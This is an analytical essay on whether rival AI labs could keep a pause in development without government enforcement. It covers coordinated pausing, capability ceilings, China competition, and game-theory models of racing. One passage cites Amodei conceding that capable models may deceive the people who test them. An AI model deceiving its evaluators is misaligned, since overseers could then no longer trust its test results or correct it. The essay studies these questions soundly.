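The signatories would still need to decide when to pause. The 2023 letter asked everyone to stop immediately, whether or not any particular model had been shown to be dangerous. In *Coordinated Pausing*, published the same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed instead that companies pause when there is evidence of danger and resume once there is evidence of safety.

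Developers would begin by testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one model, still in training, gives reliable help with making a biological weapon. Its developer stops the relevant research and development, and the other developers are notified that someone has found a dangerous capability. They then pause related work too, even if their own models have passed every test. During the pause, researchers study what the model can do and put suitable safeguards in place. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety conditions, and the procedure starts again whenever another model fails a test.

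Requiring rivals to stop too gives the company with the dangerous model a reason to be honest. If it had to stop alone after failing a test, its rivals would take the lead, so it would be tempted to test less thoroughly or explain the result away. If everyone has to stop, it loses much less by reporting a failure. However, a company that has fallen behind could stop the leaders by failing a test on purpose. The tests would need to be objective enough that no company could do this, or pass them by testing carelessly.

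The scheme also addresses part of Amodei's complaint that supporters of the 2023 letter could not say what they would do with the extra time, because researchers would have a particular capability to study and particular safeguards to build. But a pause with no fixed end could last for years if nobody knew how to make the model safe, and companies may find it easier to promise six months than an unknown period.

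Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer stop:

1. **Public pressure.** Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and the fear of criticism is the only thing that holds it to its word.
2. **A joint agreement.** The developers agree in advance on the conditions under which they will all pause.
3. **A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor, who tests everybody's models. If one model fails, the auditor notifies the other developers, and they pause as they have promised.
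4. **A legal requirement.** The law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Only the legal requirement needs a government. Under the mutual auditor, private parties do the testing, notifying and pausing, and they rely on the courts no more than the parties to any other contract do. If this arrangement worked, Pichai would be wrong that coordination needs governments.

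Governments might still have to give permission earlier than that. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a scheme in which one company's failed test holds back another company's products may look to a competition lawyer like an agreement to restrict output. If that is a serious obstacle, companies would need government permission for the joint agreement, and public pressure would be the only version they could certainly adopt without help.

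The mutual auditor is the most promising of the private versions. Public pressure is weak against a company whose tests are secret, because the public cannot object to results it has never seen. Under a joint agreement, each developer has to believe what its rivals report about themselves. With a mutual auditor, each company has to trust only one outsider and can keep its trade secrets from competitors. But an auditor can only report a breach, so the arrangement will not reassure anyone who doubts that the other companies would make a significant sacrifice in response.

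### A shared ceiling

On 30 November 2026, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their proposal resembles coordinated pausing, but it uses a measure of overall ability instead of tests for particular dangers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how far AI gets ahead of them.

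The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, though other developers may not accept that measure. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

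Like Amodei's fifth principle, Altman and Brockman's proposal could produce a pause, although they have not asked for one. But Amodei would put a government agency in charge of the thresholds, while Altman and Brockman address their proposal to the labs.

A ceiling would affect the labs differently from a pause that began for everyone on the same day. The leader would reach the ceiling first and have to wait, while the others could keep training until they caught up. No other lab could legitimately overtake the leader, but it would lose its lead. Companies near the back should therefore like the idea more than the leader does. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules because they think cautious labs should not fall behind, and they say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

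The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the original, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a fair description of the present situation, because a limit with no number restrains nobody, but it is less fair to the idea itself. If the labs agreed on a number and an outside body to measure it, they would have a more exact trigger than most earlier proposals offered. They would still have no reason to obey the limit once doing so became expensive.

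### How a safer practice might spread by itself

Unlike all these schemes, Amodei's "race to the top" needs no agreement, because each lab copies safer practices for its own reasons, such as the fear of losing recruits. Amodei says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also expects other companies to adopt published safety techniques simply because they are useful.

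*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators on the same day Amodei made it. This looks encouraging, because no official ordered him to and the two companies did not need a contract. But a few hours is too short a time for recruits to have turned OpenAI down over evaluators, so publicity or Altman's own opinion probably influenced him more than the job market did. Altman also only promised to admit evaluators, and a company can do that and go on training.

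A pause might not spread in the same way, partly because of its cost and partly because of how the mechanism works. Amodei says the mechanism is more powerful when the company setting the example is in the lead, because other companies want to match the leader. A leader that pauses for long enough loses its lead, and much of its influence, just when it needs rivals to follow. Some researchers would admire a company for pausing, but others may leave for one that is still training because they prefer to work where the newest models are.

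The race to the top is therefore more plausible for short delays than for a long pause. Anthropic has now provided a test by putting off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If competitors copied that delay, they would be giving up something valuable, which would support Amodei's theory much more strongly than their welcoming evaluators does.

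### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, a White House adviser on science and technology who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, questioned why companies that can coordinate by themselves need anything from Washington. On the night of Amodei's first essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that let people sue over harmful products.

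Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their appeal was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would protect them from competition. Two days later, in a Bloomberg interview summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng, he said that making a safe product was a basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining with it. He was open to standards for transparency and auditing if the auditors had no ties to the AI companies.

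He opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and Berkowitz lists him among those who argued that it would let adversaries catch up. He issued the dare to find out whether the companies were sincere. Still, he was challenging them to stop without help from the state, which comes close to the experiment that Pichai's remark calls for.

If the two companies had accepted a real pause and kept to it for the full term, they would have shown that rivals can comply without an enforcer. Pichai's "no way" would then have been wrong under the narrowest meaning of an effective pause. It might still have been right under a stricter one, because Sacks addressed only those two companies, and Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese developers could have used the time to overtake them. The experiment also would not have been entirely free of government influence, since the two companies already had reason to fear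 a crackdown. If they had slowed down without stopping, they would have shown only that pacing is possible.

A refusal would prove less than Sacks thought. A company that wanted favourable rules and had no intention of slowing down would refuse his dare, and so would one that sincerely wanted everyone to pause but expected to lose its place if it went first. Pichai gave Roose the second reason in 2023, and in the model of Askell and colleagues, refusing is the rational choice for a company that does not trust its rivals enough. Fear of a lawsuit could also explain a refusal, because Sacks was urging the two companies to agree while describing the legal permission they had requested as a licence to form a cartel.

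A conditional pledge would be a fairer test of sincerity. Each company could separately publish a promise to pause for six months if its named rivals made the same promise. A company afraid only of stopping alone would lose nothing by publishing the pledge. If a company's lawyers approved the wording and the company still refused, Sacks would have a much better reason to doubt that it wanted a pause.

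## The case that a pause would fail even with governments

A pause could do more harm than good even if every government that matters backed it. Some critics think it would strengthen China or lead to a faster race later. Others object to government involvement because they expect officials to protect the leading companies or keep their new powers permanently.

### Handing the lead to China

Less than a week after Pichai's interview, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He still thought people might be understating AI's danger, and feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies released products they did not understand. But he wanted the industry to write its own guidelines first, because so few officials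 understood AI that a government response would be "clumsy".

Sacks made a similar argument in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). He said an "FDA for AI", an agency that approved models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make America lose the race because America's lead was so short that "every month counts". His argument applies more strongly to a pause, which would delay American developers longer than an approval process would.

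Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country might also win by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy is criticizing Amodei's pacing plan, which would require inspections and tests before a new model reaches the public. A pause on training alone would set the United States back less in open-weight models, since American companies could still release the weights of models they had already trained.

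*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leading country and a follower six months behind. It borrows the AI Futures Project's judgement that such a follower would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as it closes in. Gan calculates that the two figures are consistent only if the follower at first gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the judgement is right, a six-month pause would shrink the American lead without ending it, and Schmidt's objection is stronger against a long pause than against the six-month one he was asked about. Under Scher and colleagues' estimate that catching up would take six months, a pause of that length would end the lead.

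These arguments concern a pause by one country. If China stopped too, neither side would gain on the other. In Gan's model, both are better off because each faces a lower risk of catastrophe and spends less on development. Each would still be tempted to continue development in secret, so the agreement would need inspections. Schmidt's objection therefore applies to a proposed joint pause only if China would refuse to sign, or would cheat and get away with it.

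China may well refuse to join a pause. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering", though he thinks its position may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei now says that America should pause only if China does. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that he rates the chances as "very low" but adds that "we should try". Schmidt's position has also shifted. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that China was not America's enemy and that the two countries should cooperate on AI. This falls well short of endorsing a joint pause, but it is hard to reconcile with treating every Chinese gain as an American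 loss.

### A faster race afterwards

Hassabis refused to sign the 2023 letter. He thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world stopped, and he wanted to know who would monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make matters worse. If AI development stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a gifted programmer working at home might then have the computing power of a present-day data centre. The frontier now belongs to a few companies whose leaders know one another, which gives some hope of cooperation, but after such a pause safety would depend on strangers.

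This argument contains two predictions, that AI would advance in a jump and that more people could take part. The equations in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) can be used to roughly estimate the size of the jump. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at nearly everything.

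Now suppose that everyone pauses for a year at the start of this period, while chips accumulate. Research restarts at twice its old speed, and the 18 months of progress take a little over 11. The 12-month pause has delayed the end of the period by only about five months. A pause halfway up the capability scale preserves more of the delay, but progress through the second half of the scale then takes about a month and a half instead of three months. Gan puts most of the danger in that second half, so people would have half as long to react to it.

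The programmer at home is less plausible. The computation that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, or grows about 32-fold in a decade, but a frontier data centre can hold more than 100,000 chips, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which would be more than enough if it continued for ten years. But the paper also treats experiments as the source of new algorithms, and experiments need chips, so this progress would slow if the pause also covered large experiments. Hassabis's worry applies better to medium-sized companies. On Gan's assumptions, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would need one year to reach the amount the leader had when the pause began.

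One remedy is to make the pause cover chips, so that nobody can add to their stock. This would probably slow AI even after the pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* used OpenAI's spending forecasts to estimate that slower compute growth would delay the date at which AI can complete month-long software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The estimate assumes that AI does not greatly accelerate its own research without extra chips, which is a bigger assumption now than in 2025. A freeze would also be expensive. Companies use the same chips to serve customers, so they would have to ration products people already rely on, and some would own half-built data centres they could not fill.

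The other remedy is to end the pause in stages. In Gan's model, a lab that has waited a year can match its original pace with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. Limiting it to one-eighth would prevent the jump and free the rest for safety research. In one policy Gan models, a lab first devotes all its compute to safety, then develops at the original pace and keeps using the remaining compute for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. With a gentler version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research, they lose 4.1%, but this version works only if safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement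 and the other figures depend on it, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than forecast it. Someone would also have to enforce the schedule on every developer while each had enough spare chips to accelerate suddenly.

Growing stocks of chips also weaken the reply to Schmidt. The more compute a country has, the sooner it can overtake the others by cheating, and the less time they have to notice and respond. In Gan's paper on agreements, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under six after two years of pause, and the two countries have reason to keep their agreement for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it means they never agree. By this reckoning, the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed would need much cheaper monitoring or a freeze on chips, which would keep the catch-up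 time from shrinking.

### Rules that suit the leaders

Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using regulation against its competitors. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic "doesn’t want to have the competition" from open-weight models, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Regulation can favor a large company because testing a model, hiring lawyers and accommodating evaluators cost a small company nearly as much. A rule that only inconveniences Anthropic can therefore put a start-up out of business.

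Critics on the left also worry about concentrated power, but they want stricter regulation. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, with two co-authors, answered the 2023 letter within days. They objected that it focused on imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands, and they asked for laws to hold the companies accountable. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, suggests that a slowdown could help the leading companies delay a strict law such as Sanders's bill and earn back what they have spent on existing models. The chance to recover that money makes a pause more suspect than ordinary regulation, because a company that doesn't have to build its next model avoids its largest expense while it keeps selling its current products.

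Sacks has also said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive while newcomers stay out. For example, regulators have made flying very safe, but two companies build most of the world's large airliners. A better reply is that a pause can help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its terms.

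| Term | Leading companies | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer must pay for tests and evaluators | Can easily afford it | May have to give up |
| The rules apply only above a certain size | Bear nearly all the cost | Bear none until they grow |
| Nobody may train a model as large as today's best | Keep selling models that nobody may match | Cannot catch up |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | Lose their lead | Can catch up |
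| Nobody may buy more chips | Keep the chips they have | Cannot get started |

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of Sacks's complaint. The complaint applies more strongly to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, although no AI company wrote it. The treaty would ban large training runs but not the use of existing models, so the owners of those models would face no new competitors while the treaty lasted. Governments could require the owners to license their models on fair terms, but that would widen access to powerful systems.

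If a pause capped models at the level of the best current one and left newcomers free to train up to it, the leading companies would lose the most. Prices would fall as rivals caught up, and the leaders would earn less and less on the billions they had spent to get ahead. If Anthropic or OpenAI campaigned for this kind of pause, it would be hard to argue that they were acting out of self-interest.

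### Powers that outlast the pause

Governments often keep powers that they took for an emergency. The best-known account of this is the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the American state through two world wars and the Depression. Higgs found that government grew in each crisis and shrank afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis. Officials and the people who benefit from a programme defend it, and everyone else gets used to it. For example, Congress introduced the withholding of income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and employers still withhold it today.

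A long pause would be unusually prone to this, because enforcement would have to become stricter as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors would start by counting chips in warehouses and eventually question scientists about their ideas.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a related argument about licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He reasoned that if AI is powerful enough to threaten civilisation, the few companies and officials allowed to use it fully will have enormous power over everybody else, and ambitious people will fight to join them. He would regulate the use of AI but not its development. His argument is strong against a pause that exempts armies or intelligence agencies, but weaker against one that also binds the state, as Yudkowsky proposed, because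 then nobody may build the stronger model.

In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (The Patriot Post, 2026), Geoffrey Douglas worries about the judgement of the officials who would regulate AI. Amodei concedes that capable models may deceive the people who test them, and Douglas doubts that a government agency would understand the models any better than their developers do. Regulators have decades of experience with aircraft and medicines but almost none with frontier AI. If nobody can measure the danger reliably, an official who wants to punish one company or favour another will easily find a technical reason to do so.

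The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms-control agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. A government has good reason to sign only if inspectors will see enough to catch cheating and little more, so negotiations limit the inspectors' powers. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed inspections for 13 years, and they ended on schedule in 2001. These limits protect governments from each other, but they don't protect a researcher whose own government wants to know what she is working on.

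Domestic law would have to protect her, for example with a right of appeal and an expiry date. Expiry dates are weaker than they look. In 2001 Congress put a four-year limit on some of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers and then kept renewing them, and the best known lapsed only in 2020. Still, governments can interfere without a new law. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026. Congress had not passed anything like the law Amodei wants, which would define a procedure for blocking a model. Such a law might restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

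### Which objections count against Pichai

Schmidt's and Hassabis's arguments are about whether a pause is wise, and they give no reason to think that companies could manage one by themselves. Their objections are harder to answer without governments, because American companies cannot bind China or freeze the world's supply of chips. The arguments about capture and abuse are about the risks of involving governments, not whether a pause needs them. Someone could accept both of these arguments, agree with Pichai that a pause is impossible without governments, and conclude that nobody should attempt one.

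Only Sacks, who dared Anthropic and OpenAI to stop on their own, denies that a pause needs governments. According to Constantin, he thinks liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. His warnings about China and regulatory capture do not support the claim that governments are unnecessary, which depends on whether rivals would keep an agreement to pause when each could gain by breaking it.

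## Whether rivals restrain themselves without an enforcer

Sacks's position would be sound if rival companies could keep an agreement that nobody enforces. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can say fairly exactly when such an agreement lasts. It depends mainly on how much a company can gain by cheating before the others notice, and on what the others can do about it afterwards.

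### One choice, made once

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. Each number is the value of an outcome to the first lab, and the second lab's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Second lab pauses | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **First lab races** | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two labs in a prisoner's dilemma each choose whether to race or pause. If the second lab pauses, the first earns 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If the second lab races, the first earns 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The first lab therefore does better by racing in both cases. The second lab reasons the same way, so both race and earn 1 each, though each would earn 3 if both paused. Promises do not help, because even a lab that fully trusts its rival to pause gains by racing.

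### The same choice every month

In a repeated game, the labs choose every month whether to pause or race, with no fixed end. Each month's earnings count for a fraction *d* as much as the previous month's, because companies prefer money sooner and the contest may end before the next month arrives. Each lab pauses until it catches the other racing, then races forever, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

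Suppose a lab values each dollar earned next month at *d* dollars today. A lab that keeps the pause earns 3 a month, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in all. A lab that cheats earns 4 once and 1 a month from then on, worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the pause is at least as good when *d* is at least 1/3. At *d* = 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 and cheating is worth 13. The fear of losing the pause is then enough to deter cheating without a court or regulator.

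The result assumes that the other lab notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unseen for *k* months, the cheating lab gets 4 in each of those months before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. The pause can then withstand a detection delay of about 10 months at *d* = 0.9, but only 2 months at *d* = 0.6. Labs that expect AI to transform their business within a year will behave more like the pair with *d* = 0.6, so their pause would fail if a training run could stay secret for three months.

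A pause with an announced end, like the six months in the 2023 letter, also gives labs a reason to race from the start. In the last month, neither lab has any remaining months of pausing to protect, so both race. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the fifth month either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Real companies can partly avoid this problem because they will still want things from one another after the pause, such as chips or a second pause.

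At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer a pause if everyone else paused too, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from this remark in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, two firms advance until each chooses to stop for good, and every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop as well.

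This reasoning fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls further behind every day until its rival finds out, and the danger keeps growing in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. When suspicion is strong, every equilibrium leads to disaster. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

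Unlike the firms in this model, companies in a real pause can restart, so each would need to keep watching the others after they had stopped.

### A prize that ends the game

Rivals' threat to race forever deters a lab from breaking a pause only if that lab expects to suffer from the race. If the first lab to build a sufficiently powerful system gains a lead that nobody can challenge, the others have no way to punish it.

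With *d* = 0.9, as before, keeping the pause is worth 30 and cheating 13. If a month of secret training also gives the cheat some chance of winning outright, and winning is worth 100, cheating becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 19%. If winning is worth 1,000, a 2% chance is enough. The rival can do the same calculation, so it may start racing merely because it suspects that the first lab has.

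People who disagree about whether companies can restrain themselves often disagree, without saying so, about how much a lead is worth. If a lead of a few months earns a few months of extra profit, as it does when a company releases a better chatbot, a repeated game is a fair model and cheating is seldom worthwhile. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that a short lead could become permanent. A company that believes this about its own models has equally strong reasons to want a pause and to break one.

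### When neither lab wants to race alone

Racing alone need not be the best outcome for a lab. If the racer builds something that nobody can control, the catastrophe will harm the racer too. Suppose the payoff for racing alone is therefore 2 instead of 4, and the rest of the table stays the same. If *p* is again the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is at least as good as racing when *p* is 50% or higher.

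This is an assurance game of the kind Askell and colleagues described, in which enough trust can replace force. Two outcomes are stable, both labs pausing and both labs racing. The labs also have to share this view of the danger. If one of them still values racing alone at 4, it will race whatever it expects the other to do, and however much the other fears the danger.

Some writers think countries misjudge what they stand to gain or lose by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and probably brings less than its supporters expect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

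*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which players race even though they expect to lose by it, because they would lose more if a rival got there first. If building the system first is worth −1 to a company and watching a rival build it is worth −5, the company builds it. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That is right for a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game a promise can work without changing the payoffs, by raising *p*.

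In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate how great the danger must be before companies that care only about profit slow down without a government. In their model, two companies can each choose any speed from a full stop to a maximum of 1, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety research, and it ends both companies' profits.

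A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. A firm that slows from top speed to the speed of safety research gives up 1 − *g* of progress per unit of time. Each unit of lost progress costs it *α* if its rival keeps racing, but only *α* − *β* if its rival slows down too, because the rival's capability then also grows more slowly. Both firms can therefore keep to the slower pace when the rate of disaster from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and both can keep racing when that rate is at most (1 − *g*)*α*.

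With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms cannot sustain pacing, and above 1 they cannot both go on racing regardless. Between the limits, either pattern can last, and the firms may be stuck in the worse one because neither can leave it without the other. If the firms are level with each other and only slightly ahead of safety, they pause until safety catches up and then pace.

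This is the best theoretical argument against Pichai, because the firms in the model are self-interested and unsupervised. They also ignore any harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about it would slow down more readily. But the model contains only two firms and no outsiders, and the result requires that safety not be too far behind. If it is, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it never stops racing. Anybody who thinks alignment research already lags badly should expect that outcome.

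Secrecy matters here too, though less when the danger is greater. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if each firm learns soon enough what the other has built but not released. A firm that cheats unnoticed for a time *L* gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival may never close. In the highest range, pacing can last however long the delay in finding out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay.

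Real people may not calculate like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on pairs of participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices, not just a taste for risk. This fits the assurance game, in which people race because they expect others to. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment did not test whether people hold back to avoid a catastrophe they would share.

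### What a fine has to do

A fine works even when the labs don't trust each other. In the original table, racing is better than pausing by one point whatever the other lab does. If inspectors catch a racing lab with probability *q* and fine it *F* points, it expects to lose *qF*, so pausing becomes the better choice once *F* is more than 1/*q*. The fine must exceed twice the gain from racing if the chance of being caught is 50%, ten times the gain if it is 10%, and a hundred times if it is 1%.

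If a secret training run is worth $20 billion to a company and inspectors catch one such run in ten, the fine has to exceed $200 billion to deter it. Few companies could pay that, and, as with damages, raising a fine beyond what a company owns deters it no further. Better detection is therefore more useful than heavier fines. A state can also withdraw a licence or send executives to prison.

Companies could arrange a smaller version of this among themselves, with a contract under which any company that cheats forfeits a deposit. According to a text by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, firms can commit themselves through contracts that national courts enforce, although many countries outlaw cartels. Like the fine, the deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, and the companies would have to hand it over before the pause began.

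### More labs, more danger

In all these calculations, a pause is harder to sustain with more than two labs. If each lab is 95% likely to comply and they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 77% with five labs and 60% with ten. In the assurance game, a lab that thought its only rival was 80% likely to pause would pause too. With four such rivals, the chance that they all pause is 41%, so if one racing lab is enough to spoil the pause, the lab would race.

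The labs don't decide fully independently, because they read the same news and hire from the same pool of people. A frightening incident could persuade all of them to pause at once, so these figures understate the chance of unanimous restraint.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If a pause needed all 72 to comply and each was 99% likely to do so, it would have about a 49% chance of holding. A pause does not need all 72, because most could not have come near the frontier, but each programme that can catch up makes it less likely to hold.

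*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race with many competitors. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

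A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with no enmity therefore does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that suits it best, given what the others choose.

Suppose that the largest possible difference in ability equals the most that a team can gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these probabilities of disaster:

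| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, nobody knows how able any team is** | 50% | 80% |
| **Enmity 1, everybody knows** | 67% | 83% |
| **Enmity 0.5, nobody knows** | 0% | 60% |
| **Enmity 0.5, everybody knows** | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous here, although more teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. Surprisingly, information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead, which a team with no information has less reason to do.

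This result differs from the finding that transparency helps because the teams in the older model choose their precautions only once, so nobody can reward or punish anyone for them. In a repeated game, players who can see what a rival does can retaliate. If evaluators reported only whether a company was keeping its promise, its rivals could retaliate without learning how close behind they were. That would be difficult in practice because a company usually breaks its promise by getting ahead, so reporting the breach would also tell rivals that it was ahead.

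Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also mention agreements that would let teams hold back more than they would out of self-interest alone, but the model includes no mechanism that would make teams keep these agreements.

### Promises with penalties

The Anh Han and colleagues have studied when it is better to punish everyone who cuts corners on safety and when to punish only those who promised not to. Their baseline model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), is a race in which safe development is slower and costs more, but careless developers may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

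Suppose carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk for everyone. Above 78%, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Enforcement is needed only between 33% and 78%, where the group would do better if everyone were careful but individuals gain by being careless.

Nobody knows in advance which zone a new technology is in, so Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let two developers choose whether to commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both make it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows the violator down. A developer that refused to commit can take risks without penalty. The researchers then calculate which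 strategies become common when developers tend to copy the most successful ones.

When the risk is low, most developers refuse to commit and take useful risks that a blanket penalty on carelessness would suppress. When the risk is moderate, the most successful developers commit, punish cheats, and stop being careful if the other side refuses to commit. Voluntary commitments improve safety at this level, most clearly where blanket penalties are costly or weak. When the risk is high, both voluntary commitments and blanket penalties lead to safety. Penalties from the wronged developer and penalties from an institution produce similar results.

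That last finding is awkward for Pichai because it suggests that the enforcer need not be a government. But these commitments are voluntary only at the start. If punishing a cheat does too much harm to the punisher relative to the harm it does to the cheat, some developers commit and then race anyway. Han and colleagues also assume that one developer can slow another down, which few AI companies could do except those that supply their competitors with chips. Enforcement would rely on legal contracts, and therefore on courts.

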